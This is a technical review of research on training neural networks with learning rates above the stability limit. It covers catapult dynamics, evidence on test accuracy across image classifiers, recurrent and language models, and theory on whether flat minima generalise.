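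The learning rate can also be adjusted as the curvature falls. In *Flatland*, Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) designed rules that choose a new η at every step, large enough that the loss sometimes rises. ηλ was usually above 2 from the start of training, yet the runs did not diverge. On image classification with K classes and squared error, some runs reduced the curvature to 2/K, which the paper proves is the lowest possible value. Those runs then stalled at nearly stationary points that appeared to be saddle points rather than minima, and the training loss stayed high for many steps. Capping the step size at K, the stability limit when the curvature is 2/K, kept the runs in regions of slightly higher curvature, and training succeeded.

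## The evidence that test performance improves above the limit

Lewkowycz and colleagues predicted that the best learning rates would lie between 2/λ₀ and the maximum trainable rate, because earlier studies had found that networks in flatter minima tend to generalise better, and a catapult ends in a flatter minimum. They tested this on four image-classification set-ups, all trained with squared error and without momentum. They measured test accuracy, not test loss.

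All runs in a comparison started from the same random weights, so differences in starting weights cannot explain why one learning rate beat another. But each set-up used only one random draw of those weights. Although Lewkowycz and colleagues mention seeing little variation, small differences between neighbouring rates may still be unreliable.

### A small network without gradient noise

In the simplest set-up, Lewkowycz and colleagues trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on 512 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They kept the training set small to make differences between learning rates easier to see. Every step used all 512 images, and training stopped when the network classified all of them correctly or physical time reached 700,000. Test accuracy was highest at a learning rate close to 12/λ₀, the expected maximum learning rate for ReLU networks. This is well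 above 4/λ₀, the learning rate up to which a copy of the network linearised after ten steps performed as well as the original.

Full-batch training has no sampling noise, so sampling noise cannot explain the improvement. Undertraining is also an unlikely cause, because the runs stopped at the same training accuracy unless they ran out of time. However, two runs that stop at 100% training accuracy may still have quite different training losses. An image counts as correctly classified once the output for the correct digit is the largest of the ten, which can happen while the squared error is still sizeable.

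### Two ways to stop a run

The three larger set-ups used mini-batches and two different stopping rules. One trained a plain convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The other two trained a Wide ResNet 28-10, which has 28 layers and ten times the usual number of channels, one on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. The 12/λ₀ row and the step counts at the two rates are derived from the published settings.

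| | Plain convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/λ₀ | 0.0001 | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| 12/λ₀ | 0.0006 | 0.84 | 2.4 |
| Rule 1: steps for every run | 437,000 | 12,000 | 38,400 |
| Rule 2: physical time for every run | 475 | 3,360 | 96,000 |
| Steps under rule 2 at 2/λ₀ | 4,750,000 | 24,000 | 240,000 |
| Steps under rule 2 at 12/λ₀ | 790,000 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
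| Common final rate | 0.00002 | 0.035 | 0.01 |
| Steps at the final rate | 50,000 | 4,800 | 7,200 |

The first rule gives every run the same number of steps, and so the same amount of computation. On CIFAR-10, the best learning rate for both networks was above 2/λ₀ and close to the maximum, beyond which accuracy dropped sharply. This comparison matters to someone with a fixed compute budget, but it is weak evidence about generalisation because runs at low rates make much less progress. In 12,000 steps, the Wide ResNet covers a physical time of about 10,000 at a rate of 0.84 but only 168 at a rate of 0.014, which leaves it close to its starting point.

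The second rule gives every run the same physical time, so a run at half the learning rate takes twice as many steps. This favours small rates by giving them more computation. For example, the Wide ResNet takes six times as many steps at 2/λ₀ as at 12/λ₀.

A second control deals with noise at the end of training. A network trained on mini-batches jitters around a minimum, and it jitters more at a larger learning rate, so a large-rate run may look worse than the minimum it has found. Lewkowycz and colleagues therefore finished the runs at the same small rate, which was 0.035 for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, a quarter of 2/λ₀.

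With both controls in place, the Wide ResNet still performed best on the test set at learning rates above 2/λ₀, for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Undertraining can't explain the worse test performance at smaller rates, because at equal physical time those runs had higher training accuracy.

On CIFAR-100, the advantage seems to appear mostly after the switch to the final learning rate. Before the switch, the test accuracies at different learning rates followed almost the same curve in physical time and levelled off at roughly the same value. Only the run at 2.5, right at the expected maximum, looked slightly different.

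Lewkowycz and colleagues also varied the L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss. Without the penalty, the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 did better at larger learning rates even when the rate was held constant, although training took a very long time. With twice the usual penalty, the best rate was still above 2/λ₀, but the advantage was smaller.

Gradient noise could still explain the Wide ResNet's improvement. The runs used batches of 1,024 images, and noise has a stronger effect at larger learning rates throughout the main stage of training. All the runs finished at the same rate, but this equalises the noise only at the end. Only the experiment on 512 digits has no gradient noise, and it is a far smaller problem.

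### The network that gained nothing

The plain convolutional network also performed best at learning rates above 2/λ₀ when every run had the same number of steps. This advantage disappeared when the runs were compared at equal physical time, with test accuracy flat up to the maximum trainable rate. Training every run at the same small learning rate at the end made no significant difference. The curvature of the solutions did not correlate with their accuracy.

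Undertraining probably explains most of the earlier gap. At a learning rate of 2/λ₀, 437,000 steps equal a physical time of about 44, less than a tenth of the 475 allowed under the second rule. The caption to these plots still lists this network among the cases where performance peaks above 2/λ₀. That is true for the fixed number of steps, but not at equal physical time, which is the comparison the text describes.

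The large learning rate did no harm here, and it reduced computation because a run at 12/λ₀ needs a sixth of the steps. But the result is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind the prediction. If lower curvature were enough to improve generalisation, this network should have improved too.

### A narrow band of starting rates

Lewkowycz and colleagues recommend a sixfold range of learning rates, from 2/λ₀ to 12/λ₀. Sadrtdinov and colleagues looked for the best starting rate within the range practitioners use and found a much narrower band. They measured this band relative to the convergence threshold, the constant rate above which training no longer settles into a minimum.

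Their work builds on *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes*, which studied networks that use batch normalisation. Multiplying the weights before a normalisation layer by a positive constant c leaves the output unchanged but divides the gradient by c. The training of these weights depends on their effective learning rate, which is η divided by their squared length and drifts during training even when η is constant. The study removed this drift by holding the total length of the weights fixed, so that they move on a sphere.

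It trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy loss for 1,000 epochs. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.) Three regimes appeared as the constant rate increased:

- **Convergence.** The training loss falls towards zero. Within this regime, a higher rate gives a lower test error.
- **Chaotic equilibrium.** The loss stops falling and hovers at a positive level, which is higher for higher rates.
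- **Divergence.** The network does no better than random guessing.

If the learning rate never changes, the best choice is the highest rate that still converges. In practice the rate almost always falls during training, so Sadrtdinov and colleagues asked which starting rate works best when the rate is lowered later. They trained a ResNet-18 on the sphere for 200 epochs at a constant rate. Then they either fine-tuned it for another 200 epochs at a small rate or kept the same rate and averaged the weights from successive epochs.

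When the initial learning rate was below the convergence threshold, neither lowering it later nor averaging brought a noticeable gain. The network was already in a minimum and stayed there. Fine-tuning at a much higher rate could help, because it triggered a catapult that moved the network to a better minimum, but the result was not considerably better than training at the higher rate from the start.

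When training started just above the threshold, test accuracy after fine-tuning at a small rate was higher than with any constant rate in the convergence regime. It also hardly depended on the small rate used. Solutions fine-tuned at different rates from the same starting point lay close together, and the error did not rise along the straight line between them. Sadrtdinov and colleagues conjecture that training in this band bounces between the walls of a bowl whose bottom contains only good solutions. In their experiments, networks trained this way also relied on fewer features of the images.

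At higher starting rates, test accuracy fell, the choice of fine-tuning rate began to matter, and the solutions grew so far apart that a straight line between them crossed regions of high training error. Lowering the rate into the good band for 200 epochs, and then to its final value, brought test accuracy back almost to the best level. Practitioners usually lower the rate gradually, which is probably why the narrowness of the band rarely causes them problems.

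Even networks trained in the divergence regime, once fine-tuned at a small learning rate, performed better on test data than networks trained at that rate from an ordinary random initialization. The suggested explanation is that divergence leaves some groups of weights with much smaller norms than others, and weights with small norms have a high effective learning rate. Part of the network then takes large effective steps even though η is small.

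The fine-tuned networks had trained for 400 epochs in total, and a constant rate might catch up if given more time. Sadrtdinov and colleagues continued constant-rate runs near the threshold for up to 20,000 epochs, until the training loss reached 0.001. Rates that had failed to converge within 200 epochs sometimes did so with longer training, and their test accuracy roughly matched that of the fine-tuned networks with the same starting rate. The benefit therefore seems to come from the high rate itself, with the later drop mainly shortening training. But the training time needed rose so steeply with the rate that they consider the best results unattainable with any constant rate.

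### Why the convergence threshold is not 2/λ₀

Both studies recommend learning rates "above a threshold", but they refer to different thresholds. The first is 2/λ₀, which is set by the curvature before the first step. The second is the convergence threshold, which also depends on the solutions available, the mini-batch noise and the length of training.

A toy problem from *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes* makes the difference concrete. The loss is

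f(x, y) = αx²/(x² + y²),

which depends only on the direction of the point (x, y). With that point held on a circle of radius 1, gradient descent converges to zero if η is below 1/α. Above that, the loss settles at ½(α − 1/η). The curvature along the circle is 2α at the minimum, so the convergence threshold of 1/α equals 2/λ *there*.

A learning rate can be below the stability limit 2/λ₀ but above the convergence threshold, or the reverse. With α = 1 and a start 30° away from the minimum, the initial curvature is 1, so 2/λ₀ = 2, while the convergence threshold is 1. A run at η = 1.5 is below 2/λ₀ but never converges, and its loss hovers at 1/6. In the solvable network of Lewkowycz and colleagues, however, every rate up to 4/λ₀ converges, which is twice the stability limit.

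Sadrtdinov and colleagues do not report λ₀, so we can't tell where their good band of learning rates lies relative to the linear model's stability limit, 2/λ₀. Their results support the general claim that learning rates too high for ordinary convergence can improve the final network, but they don't directly confirm that the improvement begins at that limit.

### The band in ordinary training

Practitioners do not train on a sphere, so both studies repeated their experiments with the usual momentum, weight decay (which shrinks the weights slightly at every step) and randomly altered copies of the training images. The first and second regimes remained, though the boundary between them was less clear. The third regime disappeared because very high learning rates now caused numerical overflow.

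In *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes*, an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 began to converge at constant rates below about 0.01 and stalled above that. With a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate smoothly to zero over 200 epochs, starting rates between 0.02 and 0.5 gave the best results. Runs that started lower spent nearly all their time in the convergence regime, while those that started higher had too little time at low rates to settle. This range is much wider than the good range with a single sudden drop, as expected if a gradual schedule passes through the band anyway.

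Sadrtdinov and colleagues found the same pattern for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has somewhat larger images. The pattern was weaker in their small convolutional network trained on the sphere, where starting just above the threshold helped less and starting too high did little harm. They guess that such a simple network has less room to improve. The plain convolutional network of Lewkowycz and colleagues also gained less than a residual network, although it differed from Sadrtdinov's in size, loss function and training method. The architecture does seem to matter, but two cases are not enough to establish a rule.

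### Sequences longer than those in training

The clearest evidence against large learning rates comes from *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, in which recurrent models fail on long sequences. How widely this result applies depends on the design of the experiment.

The data came from a simulated system with four hidden variables and random noise. At each time step, the model saw only two noisy measurements of the system and had to predict the next measurement. The model was a linear recurrent network with a hidden state of 128 numbers. It trained by full-batch gradient descent on 16,384 sequences, with a training length T of 4, 8 or 16 steps, until the training loss was within about 10⁻⁷ of its lowest possible value. The test loss was the squared prediction error on 4,096 new sequences of 10,000 steps.

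Such a network predicts the next measurement with a weighted sum of the past ones:

prediction = M₀y_k + M₁y_{k−1} + M₂y_{k−2} + …, where Mᵢ = W₃W₁ⁱW₂.

Here y_k is the latest measurement, W₂ feeds measurements into the hidden state, W₁ carries the state forward by one step, and W₃ reads out the prediction. Training on sequences of length T involves only the first T of these matrices. The study proves that the hidden state is large enough for every perfect solution to have the same first T matrices. All fully trained networks therefore make identical predictions up to length T, whatever their learning rate, and can differ only on longer sequences.

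In that setting, the predictions depend on the powers of W₁. If its largest relevant eigenvalue has size 0.99, the influence of old measurements decays. If the size is 1.01, their weight grows by a factor of about 10⁴³ over 10,000 steps, and the predictions diverge. Runs that stayed short of the edge of stability came close to the best possible predictor. In every run that reached the edge, the error either levelled off at a higher value or grew without bound. Among those runs, higher learning rates led to solutions with larger eigenvalues, and where the error grew without bound, it grew faster.

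The result shows that the flatter solutions favoured by large steps can be the wrong ones. The study suggests, but does not prove, that the flat solutions in this model tend to be those with larger eigenvalues. The result does not show that large learning rates harm ordinary generalisation, because every fully trained network in this set-up has the same test loss at the training length. The study also defines "above the limit" differently, classing a run by whether its curvature ended near 2/η rather than by whether its learning rate exceeded 2/λ₀ at the start.

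This may not carry over to other sequence models. The study cites a 2022 experiment by Anil and colleagues in which large learning rates improved length generalisation in transformers. It also shows that several published models built on Mamba, a modern recurrent design for text, get worse beyond their training length of 2,048 tokens. But those models were already trained, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of learning rate.

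### Transformers and language models

Sadrtdinov and colleagues found the same pattern in a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Initial learning rates just above the convergence threshold again gave the best test accuracy, although the advantage was slightly less obvious than in the ResNet.

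Even identifying which runs are above the limit is harder for language models. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied training runs of models with up to 787 million parameters. They replaced the loss around a checkpoint with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training on it. The simulation diverged at every learning rate, however small, because the loss curves downwards in some directions, which leaves the quadratic approximation with no minimum.

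After they corrected for those directions, the learning rate did matter. In one example, the simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual rate but diverged at 1.2 times, so the run was almost exactly at its limit. Most checkpoints behaved this way. The exceptions came from runs with a very small learning rate, for instance after it had decayed, and from runs with small batches.

A language model trained at ordinary settings often reaches the stability limit without anyone intending it, and the limit may move when the learning rate is raised. This makes it difficult to compare training below and above the limit clearly. These measurements concern stability and don't show whether training at the limit produces a better model.

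In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a momentum-free version of Muon, an optimiser that has become common for language models. In models with 22 million and 130 million parameters, they raised the learning rate at a saved checkpoint, then continued training on a schedule that ended by lowering it. The loss could rise at first and still end up lower on held-out text than it would have without the increase.

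As in the Wide ResNet experiments, the benefit appeared after the learning rate had dropped, but here it was measured in loss rather than accuracy. The higher rate may have lowered held-out loss by training the model faster, not by improving generalisation. Language models usually see most of their training text only once, so their training loss and held-out loss tend to fall together.

### How large the gain is

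Lewkowycz and colleagues call the gap at a fixed number of steps "significant" but do not state its size in the text. Sadrtdinov and colleagues likewise present theirs as curves. The accuracies they do mention show that large rates brought these simple training recipes up to the usual level but not past it. The ordinary ResNet-18 reached about 95% on CIFAR-10 from the best starting rates, which is no worse than a standard schedule achieves. The Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 came within 3% of an earlier published result for the same architecture, which had used cross-entropy and two drops in the rate.

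Large learning rates improve test performance relative to small ones. Most people who train image classifiers already get this improvement, because the usual schedules start with a high learning rate and then lower it.

| Setting | What the runs had in common | Measure | Effect of larger rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, 512 digits | Training accuracy, in most cases | Test accuracy | Best near 12/λ₀ |
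| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Physical time and final rate | Test accuracy | Best above 2/λ₀ |
| Plain convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Physical time | Test accuracy | None up to the maximum |
| ResNet-18, three image sets | Number of epochs | Test accuracy | Best just above the convergence threshold |
| Small vision transformer | Number of epochs | Test accuracy | Same pattern, slightly weaker |
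| Linear recurrent network | Near-minimal training loss | Test loss beyond the training length | Worse at the edge of stability |
| Small language models with Muon | Schedule after the checkpoint | Validation loss | Lower in some runs |

For residual image classifiers, the improvement in test accuracy is well supported. It remains after controlling for training time and final noise, and two research groups found it using different loss functions and different definitions of a "large" learning rate. The evidence that test *loss* improves is much weaker. It comes from small language models, where faster training could explain the improvement, and the one experiment that measured test loss under full-batch descent had the opposite result.

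## The view that large steps find flatter minima

The oldest explanation for these gains is that large steps lead training to flat minima, and that flat minima generalise well. It was also the reasoning behind the prediction of Lewkowycz and colleagues. As an argument it goes like this:

1. Gradient descent at a constant learning rate η can settle only at a minimum whose curvature λ is at most 2/η.
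2. Networks at low-curvature minima do better on unseen data than networks at high-curvature minima.
3. So networks trained with larger learning rates do better on unseen data.

Training with learning rate η can settle only at minima with curvature of at most 2/η. This part of the view is secure, since it is just the stability limit applied close to a minimum. Raising η from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the limit from 200 to 20, but this makes no difference to a run that would have ended at a curvature of 15 anyway. The view therefore also requires small-step runs to end at sharper minima. They often do, since networks of ordinary width tend to sharpen until they reach the limit, and very wide ones roughly keep their initial curvature unless a catapult lowers it. Most of the dispute is about whether low curvature has much to do with generalisation.

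### Why flatness might help

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in the 1990s that a flat minimum is a simple one, because its weights can be stored with fewer digits. If rounding moves the weights by a distance δ along the top eigenvector, the loss rises by about ½λδ². With δ = 0.1, the rise is a negligible 0.005 at λ = 1, but 0.5 at λ = 100. If simpler models generalise better, a network that tolerates rounding should too. They also built an algorithm that searched for flat minima. According to *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025), the algorithm gave the smallest generalisation gap (the difference between performance on training data and on unseen data) on two-class problems.

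Another reason applies to classification, where a small change in the weights slightly moves the boundary between the classes. If the loss barely changes, the boundary is probably not close to any training example, and new examples that resemble the training examples will fall on the correct side.

Much of the modern interest in this view goes back to Keskar and colleagues (2017), who found that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse test accuracy. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, saw a similar pattern when they varied the batch size and measured flatness as the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum. These results are correlations, so batch size could affect both curvature and accuracy without either affecting the other.

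### A proof for networks with one input

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the argument for a small class of networks in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*. These networks have a single number as input and one hidden layer of ReLU units, and are trained by full-batch gradient descent on squared error, without weight decay. Such a network computes a function f(x) whose graph is made of straight segments, with the slope changing wherever a unit switches on or off. The sizes of these slope changes add up to ∫|f″(x)|dx, which is zero for a straight line and large for a zigzag.

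For any weights at which the loss is twice differentiable, the network satisfies

∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ λ/2 − 1/2 + x_max√(2L).

Here L is the training loss, and the inputs lie between −x_max and x_max, with x_max at least 1. The function g depends only on the training inputs. For evenly spread inputs, it is largest in the middle and falls to zero at the outermost examples, so kinks near the edge contribute little.

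If gradient descent can settle at these weights, λ/2 is at most 1/η. At zero training loss, this limits the weighted total of slope changes to 9.5 for η = 0.1 and 1.5 for η = 0.5, so gradient descent with larger steps can settle only on smoother functions.

Kinks raise the curvature through the tangent kernel, whose largest eigenvalue is at least the squared length of the average gradient over the training examples. A unit with input weight w and output weight a makes a kink of size |aw|. If the unit is active on a share p of the examples, its average gradient is proportional to pw for the output weight and to pa for the input weight. Since w² + a² is at least 2|aw|, the unit adds at least an amount proportional to p²|aw| to the curvature. A large kink that affects many examples therefore raises λ, however the product aw is split between the two weights. The factor p² is the main factor in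 g.

Now suppose the labels contain noise. Qiao and colleagues work out a case with m evenly spaced inputs whose labels are pure noise with standard deviation σ. A network that fits every label has to zigzag:

- Neighbouring labels differ by about σ, and neighbouring inputs are about 2x_max/m apart, so the segments have slopes of order σm.
- The slope changes by about that much at most of the m examples, which adds up to order σm².
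- By the inequality, λ must then be at least of order σm² too.

Gradient descent can settle at such a solution only if the learning rate η is at most of order 1/m², where m is the number of noisy examples, no matter how many neurons the network has. With ten times as many noisy examples, the maximum learning rate is a hundred times smaller.

At a fixed learning rate, then, fitting the noise becomes impossible once there are enough examples. Qiao and colleagues derive two guarantees from this, which hold in the interior of the data, where g stays above a positive constant. With uniformly distributed inputs, this can be the middle two-thirds of the range. For bounded labels and outputs, the generalisation gap of every network with λ ≤ 2/η shrinks at least as fast as m^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors. The squared error against the true function shrinks faster still, like m^(−4/5), under some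 further assumptions:

- Each label is the true function plus independent Gaussian noise.
- The true function is bounded, and so is its total change in slope.
- The weights of the trained network are bounded.
- The network fits the noisy labels at least as well as the true function does.

In the worst case over such functions, no method's error can shrink faster than m^(−4/5), where m is the number of examples. For kernel methods, which include infinitely wide networks in lazy training, the limit is m^(−2/3). With 1,000 examples and all constants ignored, these rates give errors of about 0.004 and 0.01. This is one of the few results on large steps that directly concern test loss rather than test accuracy, and the number of neurons does not appear in it.

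The result limits how badly a large-step run can overfit, but it does not prove that a small-step run will overfit. It also does not prove that gradient descent reaches a solution that fits the labels well enough, although it did in the experiments. A minimum can also be too flat. If η is so large that every permitted function is smoother than the true one, the network underfits. The measured error fell and then rose as η increased.

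### The same function at a different curvature

Dinh and colleagues (2017) raised the best-known objection to flatness as an explanation. In a network with one ReLU unit, f(x) = a·max(0, wx), multiplying w by 10 and dividing a by 10 leaves every output unchanged. If the only training example has input 1 and target 1, the curvature at a perfect fit is a² + w², as in the two-weight valley described earlier. The curvature is 2 for a = w = 1, about 100 for w = 10 and a = 0.1, and about 10,000 for w = 100 and a = 0.01. All three networks compute the same function and have the same test loss, but gradient descent at η = 0.5 can settle only at the first, because the curvature limit is 2/0.5 = 4.

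So sharp minima can generalise as well as flat ones, and λ alone cannot determine test loss. But while rescaling can raise the curvature without limit, it cannot lower it below the value at which the two layers balance, which is 2 in this example. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, point out that the rescaling objection therefore leaves open whether flat minima can generalise badly. The inequality for one-input networks still applies, since it holds for every rescaled copy of a network, including the flattest. Under squared error, low curvature therefore rules out a wiggly function, at least away from the edges of the data, although high curvature does not prove that a function is wiggly.

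### Flat minima that overfit

Low curvature gives no such guarantee under logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, because a network can reach low curvature just by making its predictions more confident. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the output is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ when the output is 20.

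Qiao and Wang use this to construct flat solutions that overfit as badly as one likes. For m evenly spaced inputs with any labels whatsoever, including random ones, they find weights that give each training example an output of size γ with the correct sign, and whose curvature is at most of order

(m²γ + 1)e^(−γ).

With 100 examples, this expression is about 4.5 at γ = 10 and 0.0004 at γ = 20. The zigzag, which is very sharp under squared error, is therefore almost perfectly flat here at γ = 20. Its test loss is very high, because each mistake at an output of 20 has a loss of about 20.

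Flatness still helps where the network's predictions are uncertain, because low curvature again limits the changes in slope between the leftmost and rightmost uncertain examples. Qiao and Wang show that if the test loss already approaches its best possible value as m grows, however slowly, flatness improves the convergence rate in that region to m^(−2/5), which is close to optimal. In their experiments, with 400 neurons and between 80 and 400 noisy examples, gradient descent at a constant learning rate did not end up at the overconfident solutions, particularly on the larger sets. Learning rates of 0.8 and 1 gave simpler functions than 0.01. The overconfident solutions are also flat, so flatness can't explain why training avoided them, and the path of training or the size of the weights must be part of the reason. This is a difficulty for the flat-minima view because most image classifiers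 are trained with cross-entropy.

Even under squared error, flatness guarantees less as the input dimension grows. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to inputs spread uniformly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Flat solutions still generalise as m grows, but for d above 1 the worst-case gap cannot shrink faster than m^(−2/(d+1)).

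The weakness is again at the edge of the data. A ReLU unit that switches on at distance t from the centre is active only on the cap of the ball beyond that distance. The weight g for its kink is proportional to (1 − t)^(d+2), which in high dimensions is tiny unless t is small. The unit can then have very large weights while adding almost no curvature, because it is active on so few examples. A high-dimensional ball also contains exponentially many separate caps, enough for the network to fit the noise a few examples at a time. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering.

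| Input dimension d | Weight g of a kink at t = 0.9, up to a constant | Extra data needed to halve the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10⁻⁷ | 8 times |
| 10 | 10⁻¹² | 45 times |
| 20 | 10⁻²² | about 1,400 times |
| 50 | 10⁻⁵² | about 47 million times |

For solutions with small weights, which weight decay favours, the generalization gap shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, where m is the number of training examples. This holds for any input dimension d. Halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data. When d exceeds 7, the worst flat solutions provably have a larger gap than this bound.

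In one experiment, Liang and colleagues trained a network of 2,048 ReLU units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. At η = 0.9 without weight decay, λ hovered around 2/η ≈ 2.2, and each unit was active on at most about a tenth of the examples. The squared error was about 1.1, compared with about 0.06 at η = 0.01 with weight decay. The paper labels these as training errors, but they make more sense as errors against the true function, because a network that has fitted noise of variance 1 would have a squared error of about 1 against that function.

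The experiment shows that a flat solution can overfit, but not that large steps cause the overfitting, since the two runs differ in both learning rate and weight decay. CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072 inputs each and don't fill that space evenly. If they did, a theorem of this type would give no useful guarantee, but nobody has worked out what the bound becomes for data distributed like these photographs.

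### Sharper networks that generalise better

Mason-Williams and colleagues tested image classifiers and found the opposite of what the flat-minima view predicts. They trained ResNets, VGG networks and vision transformers on three sets of photographs, with and without weight decay, data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Each recipe used the same ten pairs of starting weights and data order. The regularised networks typically ended in sharper minima than the unregularised ones, and often had better test accuracy and better-calibrated probabilities. This held even for SAM, which is designed to find flat minima by keeping the loss low at nearby weights. Two of their three measures of sharpness do not change when layers are rescaled, so Dinh and colleagues' objection does not explain the result.

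Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks on a toy problem, separating two rings of points, one inside the other, and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, yet sharpness rose as the gap between the rings narrowed. This suggests that a tight boundary needs precise weights, so a sharp solution is the right one when the true boundary is tight.

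Fan and colleagues make a similar point by varying the amount of training data. They trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST, then measured how flat each solution was on the loss surface of the 1% set. All the networks fitted the 1% set, but the one trained only on that set was in by far the largest low-loss region and had the worst test accuracy. The solutions on this surface with the best test accuracy are sharp, and gradient descent almost never finds them without more data.

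This means that flatness can't be used to rank networks in general, but a comparison of learning rates keeps the data, architecture and regularisation the same. Under those conditions, flatness often does correlate with better generalisation. In the experiments of Mason-Williams and colleagues, flatter networks had clearly smaller generalisation gaps when trained without regularisation, but not when trained with both altered images and SAM. The correlation also failed in the plain convolutional network of Lewkowycz and colleagues, even though only the learning rate varied.

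### The flattest solutions of all

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, defend the more modest claim that rescaling can make a bad solution flatter, but perhaps not as flat as the flattest solution. They measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, rather than by its largest eigenvalue.

Their networks have one hidden layer and learn a multi-index model, in which the label depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input. The inputs are Gaussian, and there are about as many examples as input dimensions. For any perfect fit, they first find the flattest version that rescaling can produce. With ReLU units, its trace is about √d times the sum of the absolute output weights, after scaling each unit's input weights to length 1. This quantity doesn't depend on rescaling, so they can use it to compare different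 functions.

A preference for a low trace disfavours one natural class of bad solutions. If the input weights are nearly unrelated to the directions that matter, the network can fit the training set only with large output weights. With m training examples, its trace is then at least about √m times the lowest possible value, or about 22 times for 500 examples. Vardhan and colleagues also prove that, under further conditions, every solution whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum generalises, with a test loss that approaches the best possible as m grows.

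One of those conditions severely limits the noise, which must be smaller than about 1/√(nm), where n is the width and m is the number of examples. The width must also be at least 2m. For 500 examples and 1,000 neurons, this allows noise with a standard deviation of roughly 0.001, compared with a signal of order 1. Fitting labels this clean exactly does little harm. The result of Qiao and colleagues, by contrast, is most useful when the labels are noisy and fitting them exactly would be a mistake.

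The theorem is also only loosely connected to step size, because a large η caps the largest eigenvalue, but the trace can still be far above its minimum when many smaller eigenvalues add up. In their experiments, Vardhan and colleagues found the flattest solutions by fixing the input weights and solving for the output weights with convex optimisation, rather than by gradient descent. The flattest solution generalised in most of these tests, but not in the one with ReLU units and a single relevant direction. There is now good theoretical support, in some settings, for the claim that the very flattest solutions generalise, but rather less for the claim that a larger learning rate leads to them.

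### When training never settles

The flat-minima argument assumes that training ends at a point, but mini-batch training at a constant learning rate usually doesn't. At the edge of stability, the weights may keep moving around a bounded region indefinitely. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* therefore bounds the generalisation gap over the set of weights that the optimiser keeps visiting, known in dynamical-systems theory as the attractor. Its measure of complexity is the attractor's dimension, which need not be a whole number.

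To estimate the dimension, imagine two copies of a run with almost the same weights and the same mini-batches. In plain gradient descent, one step multiplies their separation along each eigenvector of the Hessian by |1 − ηλᵢ|. If the factor is above 1 the copies drift apart, and training is chaotic in the sense that tiny differences grow. For other optimisers, the factors are the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of the derivative of one update. Let s_k be the largest value of ln σ_k over the attractor, averaged over the random mini-batches, and let j be the largest number for which s₁ + … + s_j is not negative. The sharpness dimension is then

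SD = j + (s₁ + … + s_j)/|s_(j+1)|.

It is 0 if s₁ is negative, and equals the number of weights if the full sum never becomes negative.

Suppose a network has three weights, with ηλᵢ equal to 2.2, 0.5 and 0.1 everywhere on the attractor. The factors are 1.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and their logarithms in decreasing order are 0.18, −0.11 and −0.69. The first two add up to 0.08, and including the third makes the sum negative. So j = 2 and the dimension is 2 + 0.08/0.69, or about 2.1. Areas can still grow, but volumes shrink, which confines the weights to a set of lower dimension than the full space.

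With high probability, the gap at the worst point of the attractor is at most

2Kδ + 4B√(SD · ln(1/δ)/m) + (I + c)/√m

for every small enough δ. B is the largest possible loss, K limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and c is a constant that depends on B and the chosen probability. The term I measures how strongly the attractor depends on the particular training set, and another version of the theorem replaces it with a stability assumption. The important part is √(SD/m). The number of weights does not appear there directly, only the dimension of the set on which the optimiser moves.

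Making most directions flatter can raise the sharpness dimension, contrary to the idea that flat is good. About 18 directions with ηλᵢ = 0.01 offset one direction that expands by a factor of 1.2, but with ηλᵢ = 0.001 it takes about 182. If every direction contracts, the dimension is zero and the main term of the bound vanishes, so the bound gives no reason to prefer an unstable run over one that converges. It is more useful for comparing unstable runs with each other. It also assumes a bounded loss, but squared error and cross-entropy are both unbounded.

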